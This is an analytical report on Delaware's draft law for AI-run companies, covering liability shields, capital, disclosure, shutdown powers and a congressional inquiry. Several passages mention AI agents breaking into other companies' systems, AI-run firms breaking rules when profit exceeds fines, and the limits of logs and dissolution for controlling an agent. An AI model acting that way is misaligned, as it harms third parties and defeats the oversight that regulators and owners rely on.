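The draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, an exception to the agent's control. By contrast, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction," and Zeberkiewicz said agents could file and defend lawsuits. The draft's limit seems wise, because a program that could sue people at almost no cost might do it far too often.

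The agent would have to document "any action" it takes in a signed record, the activity log that officials have described. The member would have to keep business records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. But some people could sue a dissolved AIC up to three years after it published notice of its closing. Unless someone had already threatened to sue, the member could lawfully destroy the log before the last claims arrived.

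Many legal claims depend on what a company knew or intended. The draft presumes that an AIC knows every fact that its agent holds or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences. If the agent is a model trained on much of the internet, the AIC is presumed to know an enormous amount. An AIC that resold a recalled machine part, for example, could hardly claim that it didn't know about an old recall notice.

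Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC would have to hand over a set of notices:

- its owner's name, contact details and registration number
- the fact that the state has authorized the test, and that a liability shield applies
- a statement that Delaware does not endorse the innovation
- the date when the test will end, with a warning that it could end sooner
- where to send complaints
- the fact that, by going ahead, the counterparty accepts the Court of Chancery as the only court for disputes

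The Court of Chancery sits without a jury, so the last item could matter a lot. The AIC would not have to disclose how much money it has or state plainly that an AI agent is in charge. Counterparties would have to infer that the company is autonomous from the letters "AIC" in its name, which mean nothing to most people, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that counterparties would "know they are dealing with a temporary, autonomous entity." The committee could require more disclosures and should probably start with these two.

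### Capital and the liability shield

The draft leaves the minimum capital to the Secretary of State. It gives no range or formula, so the minimum could be $5,000 or $5 million, and it does not specify whether every AIC would need the same amount.

Besides meeting the minimum, an AIC would have to be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time to be "adequately capitalized." Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities and the minimum combined, and it would have to hold at least the minimum in cash or something close to cash. It would also need "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged." This requirement is the vaguest and could be the most important. A court might find $100,000 ample for a design studio but far too little for a freight company. The draft does not require insurance.

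The draft would give an AIC's member the same basic liability shield as an LLC's owner, plus a protection that LLC owners do not have. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, nobody could hold the member liable solely on the theory that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument. That theory would otherwise be an obvious argument against an owner who set up a company, chose the software that runs it and collected the profits.

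The shield would be weaker in other respects. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez listed three exceptions: failing to capitalize the company, fraud, and willful violation of law. The draft adds a fourth, for a member that allows business outside the AIC's stated purpose when it knew or should have known. In the draft, "willful" also covers a person who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so a careless owner could lose the shield.

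The exception for inadequate capital is less automatic than the July article suggests. Too little capital would remove the special protection against the agent-or-instrument argument, but it would not by itself make the member liable. The injured party would still have to win that argument in court.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose an AIC arranges refrigerated freight. It has $250,000 in cash, no insurance and no debts, and the Secretary has set its minimum capital at $100,000. Its agent enters the wrong temperature for a shipment, and a seafood wholesaler loses $1 million.

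If the member followed the rules and the shield works as officials have described, the wholesaler collects $250,000 and loses the other $750,000. The member loses only what it put into the company.

However, the draft also requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized," and it lets a creditor enforce this duty. After the accident, the AIC owes $1 million and has $250,000 in assets. It would need more than $1.1 million in assets to be adequately capitalized again. Read literally, the draft requires the member to pay in more than $850,000, and the wholesaler can sue to enforce this. The wholesaler would then recover everything it is owed, and the shield would have given the member almost no protection.

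The member would have good replies. The shield provision rules out personal liability "by way of contribution" if it arises solely from being the member. Another provision lets creditors of a dissolved AIC take from the member only the assets that the member received after dissolution. A court would also hesitate to read the bill in a way that defeats its main selling point. But the text includes both the duty to add capital and the creditor's right to enforce it. Legislators could and should settle this with one sentence, because under the current draft neither side could know how far the shield protects the member.

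Now suppose the member broke the rules by letting the AIC operate with $250,000 when the Secretary had set the minimum at $400,000. The member owed the AIC the $150,000 difference before the accident, so the wholesaler has a strong claim to that money. The wholesaler can also seek the remaining $600,000 by arguing that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument. If the member had used the AIC to commit fraud, the member would be liable for the whole shortfall without that argument.

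| What the member did | Wholesaler gets from the AIC | Wholesaler could get from the member |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules, and the court limits the duty to add capital | $250,000 | Nothing |
| Kept the rules, and the court applies the duty literally | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Left the AIC $150,000 short of the minimum | $250,000 | $150,000, plus $600,000 if the court accepts the agent-or-instrument argument |
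| Used the AIC for fraud | $250,000 | $750,000 |

The last column assumes that the member can pay. In the sandbox the member would itself be an entity, quite possibly an LLC formed for the purpose. If it had only $20,000, the wholesaler could get no more than that from it, even in a case of fraud, unless a court also set aside the LLC's liability shield. The applicant has to prove at the start that it has adequate capital, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC. I think this is the biggest practical gap in the design. Requiring insurance or a parent company guarantee would do much to close it.

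The wholesaler might also sue the firm that built the agent. The draft shields that firm from liability only if it is also the AIC's member, and a member remains liable for its own conduct. A developer could own the AIC through a subsidiary, but the subsidiary's shield would not protect the developer from a claim that its software was defective. Delaware's draft has no equivalent to the California law described in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026). That law, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

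### How officials could shut an AIC down

The Secretary could suspend a company's participation immediately, or revoke it and order the AIC dissolved. She would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the member had broken the rules or was about to. The grounds also include anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents," which could cover almost any conduct. The member could appeal only to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary chairs.

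The July article mentioned suspension and revocation but described dissolution as something officials would ask the Court of Chancery to order. The draft also allows dissolution by the court. A creditor, the Secretary or the attorney general could apply to the court, which could dissolve the AIC for having too little capital, breaking the law, straying from its purpose or going 30 days without an agent. The court could also choose a milder remedy. This would help an injured business, which would not have to wait for the state to act.

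Such broad powers are hard on the companies but defensible in an experiment that they join voluntarily. The powers may be less effective than they look, though, because legally dissolving a company does not stop its agent from running. The state would depend on the member to turn the agent off, and its only evidence of the shutdown would be the member's sworn statement.

The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened. Each test could last up to 24 months from registration, so only companies that registered in the first six months could run a test for the full 24 months. The whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. If the bill became law at the end of June 2027, it would expire at the end of June 2030.

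The July article mentioned only the 30 months. The difference matters to creditors because the draft has no rule for an AIC that has unpaid debts when the act expires. A court would have to decide whether the shield and its exceptions still applied.

### What the public could see

Records that companies submitted to the Secretary or the committee would not be public records under Delaware FOIA. The exemption would cover applications, periodic reports, accident notices, and any of the agent's inputs and outputs that the state obtained. Committee members would have to keep these records confidential, and the four legislators on the committee could not share them with colleagues. Officials could pass records to state and federal agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and the state auditor, but the list of permitted recipients does not mention Congress.

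The exemption would apply only to records from the sandbox, which does not exist yet. It would not allow officials to withhold papers about how they prepared the bill, though other exemptions might.

The public would still see each AIC's certificate and, in most cases, any lawsuit against it. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. It would have to list the waived rules in each approval order. The exemption probably does not cover those orders, since the committee would write them itself, but the draft does not require it to publish them.

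A business deciding whether to trust an AIC could therefore look up its owner and purpose, but not its capital or its accidents. Quinn reported that the exemption raised questions about transparency and accountability. Secrecy is easy to justify for software and business plans, since few companies would apply if their rivals could read them, but much harder to justify for accidents, because the purpose of a test is to learn what goes wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the point was to try out this kind of commerce "in daylight," and did not mention the exemption.

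### Objections from lawyers and researchers

In *Alternative Entities*, a July post on a corporate lawyers' blog, Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want a legal entity that protects "the owners of Skynet," the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also reported that another blogger, Ann Lipton, had questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they expected. The draft gives some support to both the worry that owners would get too much protection and the worry that they would get too little. It protects them generously against the agent-or-instrument argument, but the duty to add capital could wipe out the shield.

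Supporters reply to Jenkins that a ban would not work. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also point out that the corporation and the public benefit corporation were controversial at first but were later widely adopted by businesses. The comparison is a little selective because it leaves out the company forms that failed. Their argument that an AIC gives injured people a company to sue is a better answer to Jenkins.

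#### When the agent's contract binds the company

An agent's signature binds a company if the company gave the agent authority to sign (actual authority) or led the other side to believe that it had (apparent authority). The June draft has no rule that a contract binds an AIC only if a compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, wrongly claims that it does. The mistake is important because such a rule would have created a captive market for compliance-software firms like Norm Ai.

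The draft makes the manager an agent of the AIC and leaves most of the rest to ordinary law. Suppose a private operating agreement limits purchases to $50,000, and the AI agent orders $80,000 of office chairs from a supplier that has never seen the agreement. According to the newsletter, the contract would probably still bind the AIC, and that seems right.

The answer may differ if the agent orders $80,000 of computer servers for an AIC whose stated purpose is to trade in office furniture. The draft gives an AIC power to act only within its statement of purpose. It also treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings, even if they have not read them. The AIC could therefore argue that it had no power to buy the servers and that the supplier should have known. Delaware's general corporation law largely prevents corporations from escaping contracts in this way, but the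 draft has no matching provision.

The newsletter's author reports drafting Delaware operating agreements for three decades without seeing a dispute over authority that depended on the certificate of formation. Under this draft, such disputes could easily depend on it, so suppliers would have to read a document that hardly anyone reads today.

#### Whether other states would respect the shield

Courts usually apply the law of a company's home state to decide whether its owners owe its debts. The newsletter reports that scholars have begun to ask whether another state's court would do so for an AIC that had harmed one of that state's residents. Unlike a counterparty, who would have accepted Delaware's courts after receiving the notices, an injured bystander in New Jersey would not have agreed to anything. The draft acknowledges that another state's law might govern the AIC's own liability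 for such an injury.

Other states already respect the liability shields of Delaware LLCs, and most courts would probably start by applying that rule. But if a resident of the state was badly injured and the company had almost no assets, a judge would have a strong reason to look for an exception.

#### Whether anyone could be punished

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, object that nobody can imprison a program. According to Markovic, they argue that an AI-run company can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the managers of a human-run competitor also risk prison. They also imagine thousands of such companies, registered in the Marshall Islands, that move assets among themselves and file court challenges whenever a regulator goes after one.

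Delaware's sandbox would make that scenario difficult. Each test needs its own application and approval, an AIC cannot own another AIC, and only the member can start lawsuits in an AIC's name. But the approval requirement is in the sandbox part of the draft, so if legislators later kept only the company-law part, an owner could form as many AICs as it could afford to capitalize.

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control and responsibility. The draft requires only a human point of contact, who would answer the state's questions but would not have to control the agent or be responsible for what it did.

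Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, and co-authors (2026) argue for companies that humans own and AIs run. On their view, the company ties the AI's actions to a human owner and holds the resources the AI needs for its goals, so the AI has something to lose and will respond to the threat of liability. But they are describing what should happen "in equilibrium," after incentives and selection have taken effect. A two-year test of a few new companies would be far from equilibrium, and an AIC with little capital would not have much to lose.

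#### Whether the state could keep watch

Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Delaware's main answer is the activity log. Chandrasekaran told Spotlight Delaware that the agents in her research can generate about 10,000 pieces of code in a few minutes. If an AIC worked at a similar pace, a state office would need its own software to read the log.

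The draft also requires a record of the agent's actions, but not of its reasons for them. The presumption that the agent intended its actions partly makes up for this in civil cases, but would help much less in a criminal trial, where prosecutors normally have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The record would be most useful after something had gone wrong, when an injured party's lawyers knew which day's entries to ask for.

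## What James Comer alleged and demanded on 26 October 2026

TechSpot reported that Comer, a Kentucky Republican, wrote to Meyer on October 26, 2026, asking for documents about the AIC, including details of safety assessments and industry involvement.

The House Oversight Committee publicized the letter the same day in a press release announcing an investigation into the "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in Delaware's initiative. Targeted News Service carried the release on October 27. Comer alleged that owners could escape liability for harm done by AI, and that powerful AI firms and their investors would benefit. He also said undisclosed interests might be using state initiatives to seek anti-competitive rules, and complained that the process lacked transparency.

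Comer's claims about harm were predictions, since no AIC existed and nobody had introduced the bill. His claims about influence and secrecy concerned alleged past events, so documents could confirm or refute them much more firmly.

The request for safety assessments may produce little, because the draft leaves each applicant to describe the risks of its own project and there are no applicants yet. Somebody could still have assessed the plan as a whole, for example by asking what happens if an agent empties a company's bank account overnight. Any such paper would probably be in the files of the Secretary's group or the Sandbox Subcommittee. If nobody wrote one, Delaware officials could honestly say so, but that would help Comer's case.

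The request about industry is better targeted, because emails, meeting notes and agreements would show which companies officials spoke to, when, and what those companies wanted. Norm Ai, which leads the partnership with the state, should also have copies of anything it exchanged with officials.

### The federal interest in a state's company law

Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. States write most U.S. company law, so it is fair to ask why a Kentucky congressman should be concerned with Delaware's.

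The best reason is that Delaware's law affects people far outside Delaware. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there, according to Quinn, and they do business all over the country. An AIC's delivery truck could injure someone in Louisville who could not vote for the legislators who created its liability shield.

Congress could deal with that problem narrowly, for instance by requiring every AI-run company that does business across state lines to carry insurance. A law restricting state AI initiatives in general could backfire. Depending on its wording, it might override California's law against blaming an AI's independence for the harm it causes. Some AI firms would then find it easier to avoid paying for that harm, which Comer says he is worried about.

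### Whether owners could escape liability

Readers can check each of Comer's allegations against the June draft and the plan's history. The comparisons here are analysis, not Delaware's reply to him.

He is right that an injured person could go unpaid while an AIC's owner kept its other assets, but the same is true of any LLC. This is an argument against AICs in particular only if they would leave victims worse off than LLCs with human managers would.

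Suppose a company inspecting storage tanks carelessly misses a leak, causing $1 million of damage to a neighbor's land. If the company is an ordinary LLC, it might have $20,000 to pay the neighbor. The neighbor could also sue the manager who did the inspection and might collect another $80,000 from that person's savings, for a total of $100,000. If the company is an AIC, there would be no human manager to sue, but the company would have to hold the minimum capital set by the Secretary of State.

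| Who inspected the tank | From the company | From the manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC with a careless human manager | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| AIC with a $25,000 minimum | $25,000 | Nothing | $25,000 |
| AIC with a $250,000 minimum | $250,000 | Nothing | $250,000 |

These figures are invented. If nobody has insurance, the AIC holds only the minimum, and its owner followed the rules and owes nothing more, then the neighbor is better off with an AIC only if the minimum is above $100,000. The draft does not give a minimum, so neither Comer nor Delaware can yet show who is right about cases like this one.

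Comer has a stronger point about the extra protection for owners. Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is "like any limited liability company." But the bill also protects owners against the agent-or-instrument argument, a protection LLC owners do not have.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the proposed shield seemed too generous and not well enough justified, according to TechSpot. Owners would probably want the extra protection because someone who picks an AI agent, puts it to work and takes the profits looks a lot like an employer, and employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do on the job. If courts treated AIC owners the same way, the shield would be worth little and few companies would apply. This explains why companies would want the rule, but the public still needs a reason to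 grant it. Earlier drafts and the drafters' correspondence could show who proposed the rule and whether anyone suggested compulsory insurance in return.

The shield is also easier to keep than some accounts suggest. The Innovation Attorney lists three conditions for keeping it: adequate capital, a log of the agent's activity, and a notice to every counterparty. The Delaware General Assembly draft requires the log and the notices, but its exceptions to the shield do not specifically mention them. An owner who deliberately skipped the log might lose the shield for willfully breaking the law, but one whose logging software failed for a week probably would not.

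TechSpot's article on the letter adds that putting an AI agent in charge of a company seems rash, because AI agents have recently broken into other companies' systems. The draft partly addresses this by presuming that an agent intended what it did, so an AIC would struggle to claim that a break-in was an accident.

But the victim of a break-in could be anywhere, would never have agreed to deal with the AIC, and could lose far more than the company holds. To recover the rest, the victim would have to overcome the liability shield. The shield has an exception for willful lawbreaking, but a court would have to decide whether it covers an owner who never told the agent to hack anyone. This seems a better example for Comer than an ordinary broken contract, since a business can ask for a guarantee before signing.

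### Whether powerful AI firms would benefit

In one sense the draft supports Comer, because a liability shield is worth more to a rich owner than to a poor one. A startup with $30,000 can lose no more than that in a lawsuit, whatever the law provides. A company with $5 billion has much more to protect, and nothing in the draft prevents it from applying through a Delaware subsidiary.

However, a rich company can already put a risky project into an LLC. The AIC would add legal recognition for the AI manager and the extra protection for the owner. That is a real gain, but a smaller one than Comer's allegation suggests.

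The AIC could even be a bad deal for firms that build agents and sell them to others. The draft would not shield a developer that did not own the AIC. If an AIC ran out of money and had no human manager to sue, the victim's lawyers would turn to the developer. Developers would face more of these claims as the number of thinly funded AICs grew. They might accept that in return for a new market.

Comer's point about investors is true but not very informative. An AIC has only one member, which during the test would be a company or similar entity, so outside investors would have to put their money into that member. They would normally be protected from its debts, just as investors in corporations already are.

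The test would probably be too small to make anyone rich, since AICs could deal only with other entities, not ordinary consumers. A permanent form of company that founders across the country might use would be worth more, and a firm that helps design the test could influence the rules for that permanent form. Only the records of officials' contacts with industry could show whether any firm has tried to do so.

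### Whether hidden interests sought anti-competitive rules

Norm Ai's interest was already public when Comer wrote. Its chief executive had publicly backed the plan fifteen weeks earlier, in a July article (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The substance of the company's arrangement with the state remains undisclosed, including whether it involved payment and whether Norm Ai influenced the bill.

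The Innovation Attorney goes further than the evidence when it says the bill was "drafted alongside Norm Ai after its $1.2 billion valuation in June 2026." The available draft is dated June 2, so almost all the work on it must have come before any valuation that month. Norm Ai could still have commented on that draft earlier or on later versions. Emails from the first half of 2026 would be the best evidence of whether it did.

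The technology firms that the governor's office mentioned but did not name in July 2025 fit Comer's suspicion better, as do the members of the Secretary's drafting group, whose names the Delaware AI Commission left out of its annual report. But neither group necessarily wanted to keep competitors out, since a company might just want permission to try something new.

AI money has also reached Delaware politics by another route. News From The States reported that the Statehouse Fund began a half-million-dollar campaign in the attorney general's race after receiving $525,000 from Public First Action, a national political organization. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, but the AI developer Anthropic has reported giving it $40 million. An AI company's money can therefore pass through two organizations before it reaches a state race. The campaign has no apparent connection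 to the AIC, and the attorney general would have only one of the ten votes on the sandbox committee.

The draft contains no rule that openly favors established AI firms. Any Delaware entity could apply, and the $1,000 annual tax would deter few. A very high capital minimum could exclude small companies, but it would also protect the people they might harm. It would therefore be poor evidence of a plot unless the records show that a larger competitor asked for it.

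The waivers are a more serious competition problem. Suppose two companies arrange warehouse space, and state licensing costs each of them $40,000 a year. If one moves its business into an AIC and gets the licensing rule waived, it can undercut the other, which still pays. The second company could apply for a waiver only by setting up its own AIC and letting an AI agent run it. It might not find out about the first company's waiver, because the draft does not require the committee to publish its approval orders.

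The licensing agency would have to agree to the waiver, which is some protection. But agencies might overlook competitors who can't object because they don't know about the application. Publishing every waiver would be an easy fix, and worth making even if Comer is wrong about hidden interests.

### Whether the process lacked transparency

Comer's complaint about transparency is partly right. Officials were fairly open about their plans but much less open about who helped make them.

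A good deal of information about the project was public before October 2026. Legislators voted publicly on the resolution that began it, and the commission gave notice of at least one meeting of its Sandbox Subcommittee. The full draft was online by the end of June. In July the Secretary of State promoted the idea in a national magazine, which suggests officials were not trying to hide it.

But some of this openness may have depended on reporters. When Quinn explained the proposal in November, she linked to a copy of the draft on Spotlight Delaware's website, not the state's. The Secretary's group also worked on the structure outside the subcommittee's public meetings, and her department later refused to answer WHYY's questions about its agreements with Norm Ai. Nothing in the 36-page draft shows who suggested any part of it.

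The draft's exemption from Delaware FOIA supports a complaint about how the state would run the program, but it is not evidence that officials hid how they designed the program.

Delaware could answer much of the complaint without handing over thousands of emails. It could publish the names of the people in the Secretary's group and any agreement with Norm Ai, with real trade secrets blacked out. If there is no written agreement, the state could say so.

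## What a House committee can require of a state governor

Comer's letter to Meyer was a document request, and a governor who ignores one breaks no law. Committees still get most of their information this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's research staff. Many recipients comply at least in part, often because they would rather negotiate than wait for a subpoena.

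Meyer was free to refuse, but knowingly making a false statement in a committee's investigation can bring up to five years in prison, even for someone who is not under oath. Destroying or hiding records to obstruct an inquiry is also a crime.

### From a letter to a court order

| Step | Who decides | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | The chairman | No legal penalty |
| Subpoena | The chairman | Exposure to a contempt vote or a lawsuit |
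| Criminal contempt | The committee, the full House, then the Justice Department | A fine and up to a year in jail, if a court convicts |
| Civil lawsuit | The House or its leaders, then a federal judge | A court order, with penalties for defying it |

Comer can sign a subpoena without a committee vote. Most House committees give their chairman this power, usually provided he first notifies or consults the senior member of the other party, here Robert Garcia, a California Democrat. House rules allow subpoenas to any person or entity, "whether governmental, public, or private," which seems broad enough to cover a governor's office. But those rules cannot give the House more power over states than the Constitution allows.

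Meyer would have a legal duty to obey a valid subpoena, and he generally couldn't ask a judge to cancel it in advance. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and the Supreme Court has applied that protection to subpoenas. To challenge the subpoena, he would have to refuse to comply, wait for the House to act, and then raise his objections. If those objections failed, he could be convicted of a crime.

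If the committee reported Meyer's refusal and the full House voted for contempt, the Speaker would send the case to a US attorney. The Justice Department maintains that it can still decline to prosecute. It has usually spared federal officials who refused on the sitting president's instructions, but Meyer, a Democratic governor facing a Republican administration, could not count on the same treatment. A conviction would punish Meyer but would not necessarily get Comer any documents.

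A civil lawsuit is better suited to getting documents, because a judge can order their release. However, the House has no equivalent of the federal statute that lets the Senate sue over its subpoenas. When a House committee sued Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2020 that the committee had enough at stake to sue. Three of the court's judges then ruled that no law gave the House a right to bring the case. The full court vacated that ruling after the two sides settled in 2021, so it remains unsettled whether the House has that right.

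The House also has an old power to have its Sergeant at Arms arrest people, but neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s, and the House is unlikely to use it against Delaware officials.

The committee could also question officials under oath in private. A Delaware official would have to bring a private lawyer, because the committee's rules keep out lawyers for an agency under investigation. House committees also consider themselves free to reject attorney-client privilege, which normally keeps legal advice confidential, but the Supreme Court suggested in passing in 2020 that the privilege might still apply. The question could matter in Delaware, where a lawyer in private practice was the bill's main drafter and the files may contain much legal advice.

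### The need for a legislative purpose

Congress may investigate only to help it do its own work, which is mainly making laws. In practice this rule seldom stops a committee.

*McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) arose from a Senate investigation into why the attorney general had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal. The Senate demanded testimony from his brother. A lower court thought the senators were really putting the attorney general on trial, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Because Congress could pass laws about how the Justice Department worked, the Court presumed that the Senate wanted the testimony to help it legislate.

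*Watkins v. United States* (1957) is more helpful to a reluctant witness. The Court threw out a contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The justices added that Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure." But they declined to examine committee members' motives, so Meyer would gain little in court by arguing that a Republican chairman wanted to embarrass a Democratic governor eight days before an election.

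Comer's warning that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation helps his case, because Congress can regulate business across state lines and AI-run companies would do plenty of it. He would also have to stay within his committee's jurisdiction, which is mainly the federal government but, under House rules, includes its relationship with the states. I think he would probably pass both tests, at least for documents about how these companies would affect people outside Delaware.

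*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers. Judges must consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The Congressional Research Service considers these questions to be designed for presidents, but state officials have tried to use them too.

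### Whether Congress can compel state officials

No Supreme Court decision settles how far a congressional committee can compel a governor. The argument for Congress is that its power to investigate extends as far as its power to legislate. If Congress can override a state's law on AI-run companies, it should be able to find out how that law would work and who asked for it. Otherwise, a governor could withhold facts that any private company would have to provide.

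States can argue that they are governments in their own right, not departments that Congress supervises. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state officers to run a federal program, though it left open whether Congress can require them to supply information. Delaware could add that Comer wants to see how a state prepared a bill for its own legislature. If Congress could see every such file, officials might stop putting frank advice in writing.

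The courts have come close to deciding what a House committee can require of a state governor, but have not done so. In *Tobin v. United States* (1962), the head of the Port of New York Authority, an agency that New York and New Jersey ran together, had been convicted of contempt for withholding internal papers from a House subcommittee. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the conviction because the House had not clearly authorized an investigation "sure to provoke" such difficult constitutional questions. Congress had approved the agreement that created the Authority, so its claim to those papers was arguably stronger than any claim to the drafts of a Delaware bill.

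State officials have also refused House subpoenas. In 2016 a House committee subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, who were investigating ExxonMobil over climate change. Both would not comply, partly on federalism grounds, according to testimony to the House Science Committee that year. The House never voted to hold them in contempt.

The most useful recent arguments come from a dispute in New York. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Mark Pomerantz, who had worked on the Manhattan district attorney's investigation of Donald Trump. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2023) sued to stop him from testifying and argued that the *Mazars* test should also apply when Congress intrudes on a state's affairs. The House Office of General Counsel (2023) replied that *Mazars* was the wrong framework and that the subpoena had a valid purpose anyway.

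Judge Mary Kay Vyskocil sided with the House, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Vyskocil Denies DA Bragg's Request to Enjoin Pomerantz's Testimony*. She noted that the district attorney's office had spent federal forfeiture money on its investigations of Trump, and that the committee was considering changes to federal law. An appeals court put her ruling on hold, and the two sides then settled.

Delaware would have a stronger case than Manhattan did in one respect, because no federal money appears to be behind the AIC plan. It would also have a fair argument under *Mazars*, if a court applied that test, because Comer could get some of the same information from Norm Ai. A subpoena to Norm Ai would mostly avoid the question of state power. Delaware could still sue to block it, as Manhattan did when Pomerantz was subpoenaed, but it would have to explain why a private firm's emails were part of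 the state's protected business.

A court would probably try to avoid the constitutional question, as the judges did in *Tobin*. If it couldn't, I expect Comer would do better with a narrow request about contacts with companies than with a demand for every internal draft.

### Delaware's immigration subpoena

Delaware had already lost one court case over a federal subpoena in 2026. In April 2025, the state's Department of Labor received a subpoena from Homeland Security Investigations, part of the federal immigration agency ICE, for wage reports from fifteen Delaware businesses. The department ignored it, and a federal judge enforced it a year later in *United States of America v. Delaware Department of Labor* (2026).

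On May 27 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, refused to let the state delay handing over the records, according to WGMD's *Delaware Ordered by Third Circuit Court to Comply with Immigration Subpoena* (2026). Delaware handed them over the next day. That made the appeal pointless, and the court dismissed it in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Dismisses Delaware Appeal in DHS Records Clash* (2026), so it never decided whether the trial judge was right. Attorney General Jennings called the dispute "a fight worth losing on our feet," WHYY reported, which suggests Delaware's leaders are willing to resist Washington even when they expect to lose.

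The case is weak evidence of whether Comer could win. A federal law lets immigration officers demand records and ask a court to enforce the demand, so the judge's role was limited. The state also collected the wage reports under a system that federal law requires. Comer has no comparable law to rely on, and he wants papers about a state's own bill.

The trial judge also found that federal law overrode a state law against releasing the wage records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Can for Now Refuse DHS Employer Data Ask, 3rd Cir. Says* (2026). That reasoning may not apply to a committee's subpoena, because a subpoena is not a law passed by both chambers.

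A congressional subpoena is in one way riskier to ignore, because willfully defying a valid committee subpoena is a crime. Refusing an agency carries no penalty until the agency gets a court order. But the agency still needed almost fourteen months, even though it had an easier route to the documents than a committee would.

### The committee's demands on other governors

The House Oversight Committee wrote to California as well as Delaware. Its *Letters* page lists a letter of March 23, 2026, to Governor Gavin Newsom about fraud in hospice programs, and the committee wrote to him again on May 26. The page lists no replies, so it is unclear what either letter produced. The federal interest in hospice fraud is clearer than in Delaware's case because Medicare, a federal program, pays for most hospice care.

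Three other Democratic governors, JB Pritzker of Illinois, Tim Walz of Minnesota and Kathy Hochul of New York, testified before the committee in June 2025 about their states' immigration policies after Comer asked them to appear. They came without subpoenas, so their appearance did not test whether Congress could have forced them to testify. It does show that a public invitation can be enough when governors are willing to defend a policy on television.

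### The change of chairman in January 2027

Comer had little time to force an answer. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, 55 days after the deadline in his letter. Republican leaders could fit a subpoena, a committee report and a vote of the full House into that period if they made them a priority, but a contested lawsuit would almost certainly take longer.

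Unfinished inquiries and subpoenas do not automatically carry over to a new House, so the next chairman would have to reopen the Delaware inquiry and issue any new subpoena. If Comer stayed on the committee in the minority, he could still write letters and publish what he had learned, but he could not compel anyone to answer.

Garcia is poised to become chairman of the House Oversight Committee, according to NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026). On November 18 he told relatives and allies of President Trump to preserve records for investigations in the new Congress. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) lists his four subjects: profiteering by the Trump family, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security, and the Jeffrey Epstein files. His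 position on the Delaware inquiry is not public.

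## How Delaware's officials answered

Only one answer from a Delaware official can be confirmed. Meyer's office told the technology site Ars Technica that it was reviewing Comer's letter, TechSpot reported on October 28, two days after Comer wrote.

The public record up to December 6 does not show whether Delaware gave the committee any documents by the November 9 deadline, arranged an extension or a briefing, or had a reply acknowledged. Any of these could have happened privately, and officials may have said more to local reporters.

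### The governor

The statement to Ars Technica confirmed little more than that the governor's office had the letter. It did not address liability, outside influence or transparency, and it took no position on Congress's right to ask. Meyer could later have sent Comer all of the requested material or none of it without contradicting the statement. This was a normal response for the first two days, when his lawyers had probably only just read the request, but it would be inadequate as a final answer.

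Meyer had replied cheerfully and much more readily to Mark Cuban's post on X in April, but that reply carried far less legal risk than a statement to Congress.

He had a chance to say more on October 29, when he appeared on the radio program *Ask Gov. Meyer*. The summary of Delaware Public Media's *Episode 12* (2026) lists the main topics as the midterm election, education funding and accountability, and managing development, along with questions from students at Polytech High School. It does not mention Comer or AI-run companies. A student could still have asked about them, but the producers evidently did not consider the inquiry one of the month's top issues. That is understandable, since the election was five days away and school funding affects far more people in Delaware than a type of company that does not exist yet.

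Meyer could also have replied that both parties had backed the project, which would have helped against any suggestion that the AIC was a Democratic favor to the AI industry. But Comer still would not have learned which companies had talked to the state, because Republican legislators might not have known either.

### The November 9 deadline

Comer gave Delaware two weeks, or ten working days including Election Day, which was very little time for a full search. The project was fifteen months old, and the relevant emails were probably spread across the governor's office, the Department of State, the attorney general's office and the Delaware AI Commission. Lawyers would have had to check them for legal advice and trade secrets before release.

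Someone in the Department of State could presumably have listed the members of the Secretary's drafting group in an afternoon and found any signed agreement with Norm Ai almost as quickly. A request for more time would therefore have been reasonable for the emails but harder to justify for the member list and the agreement.

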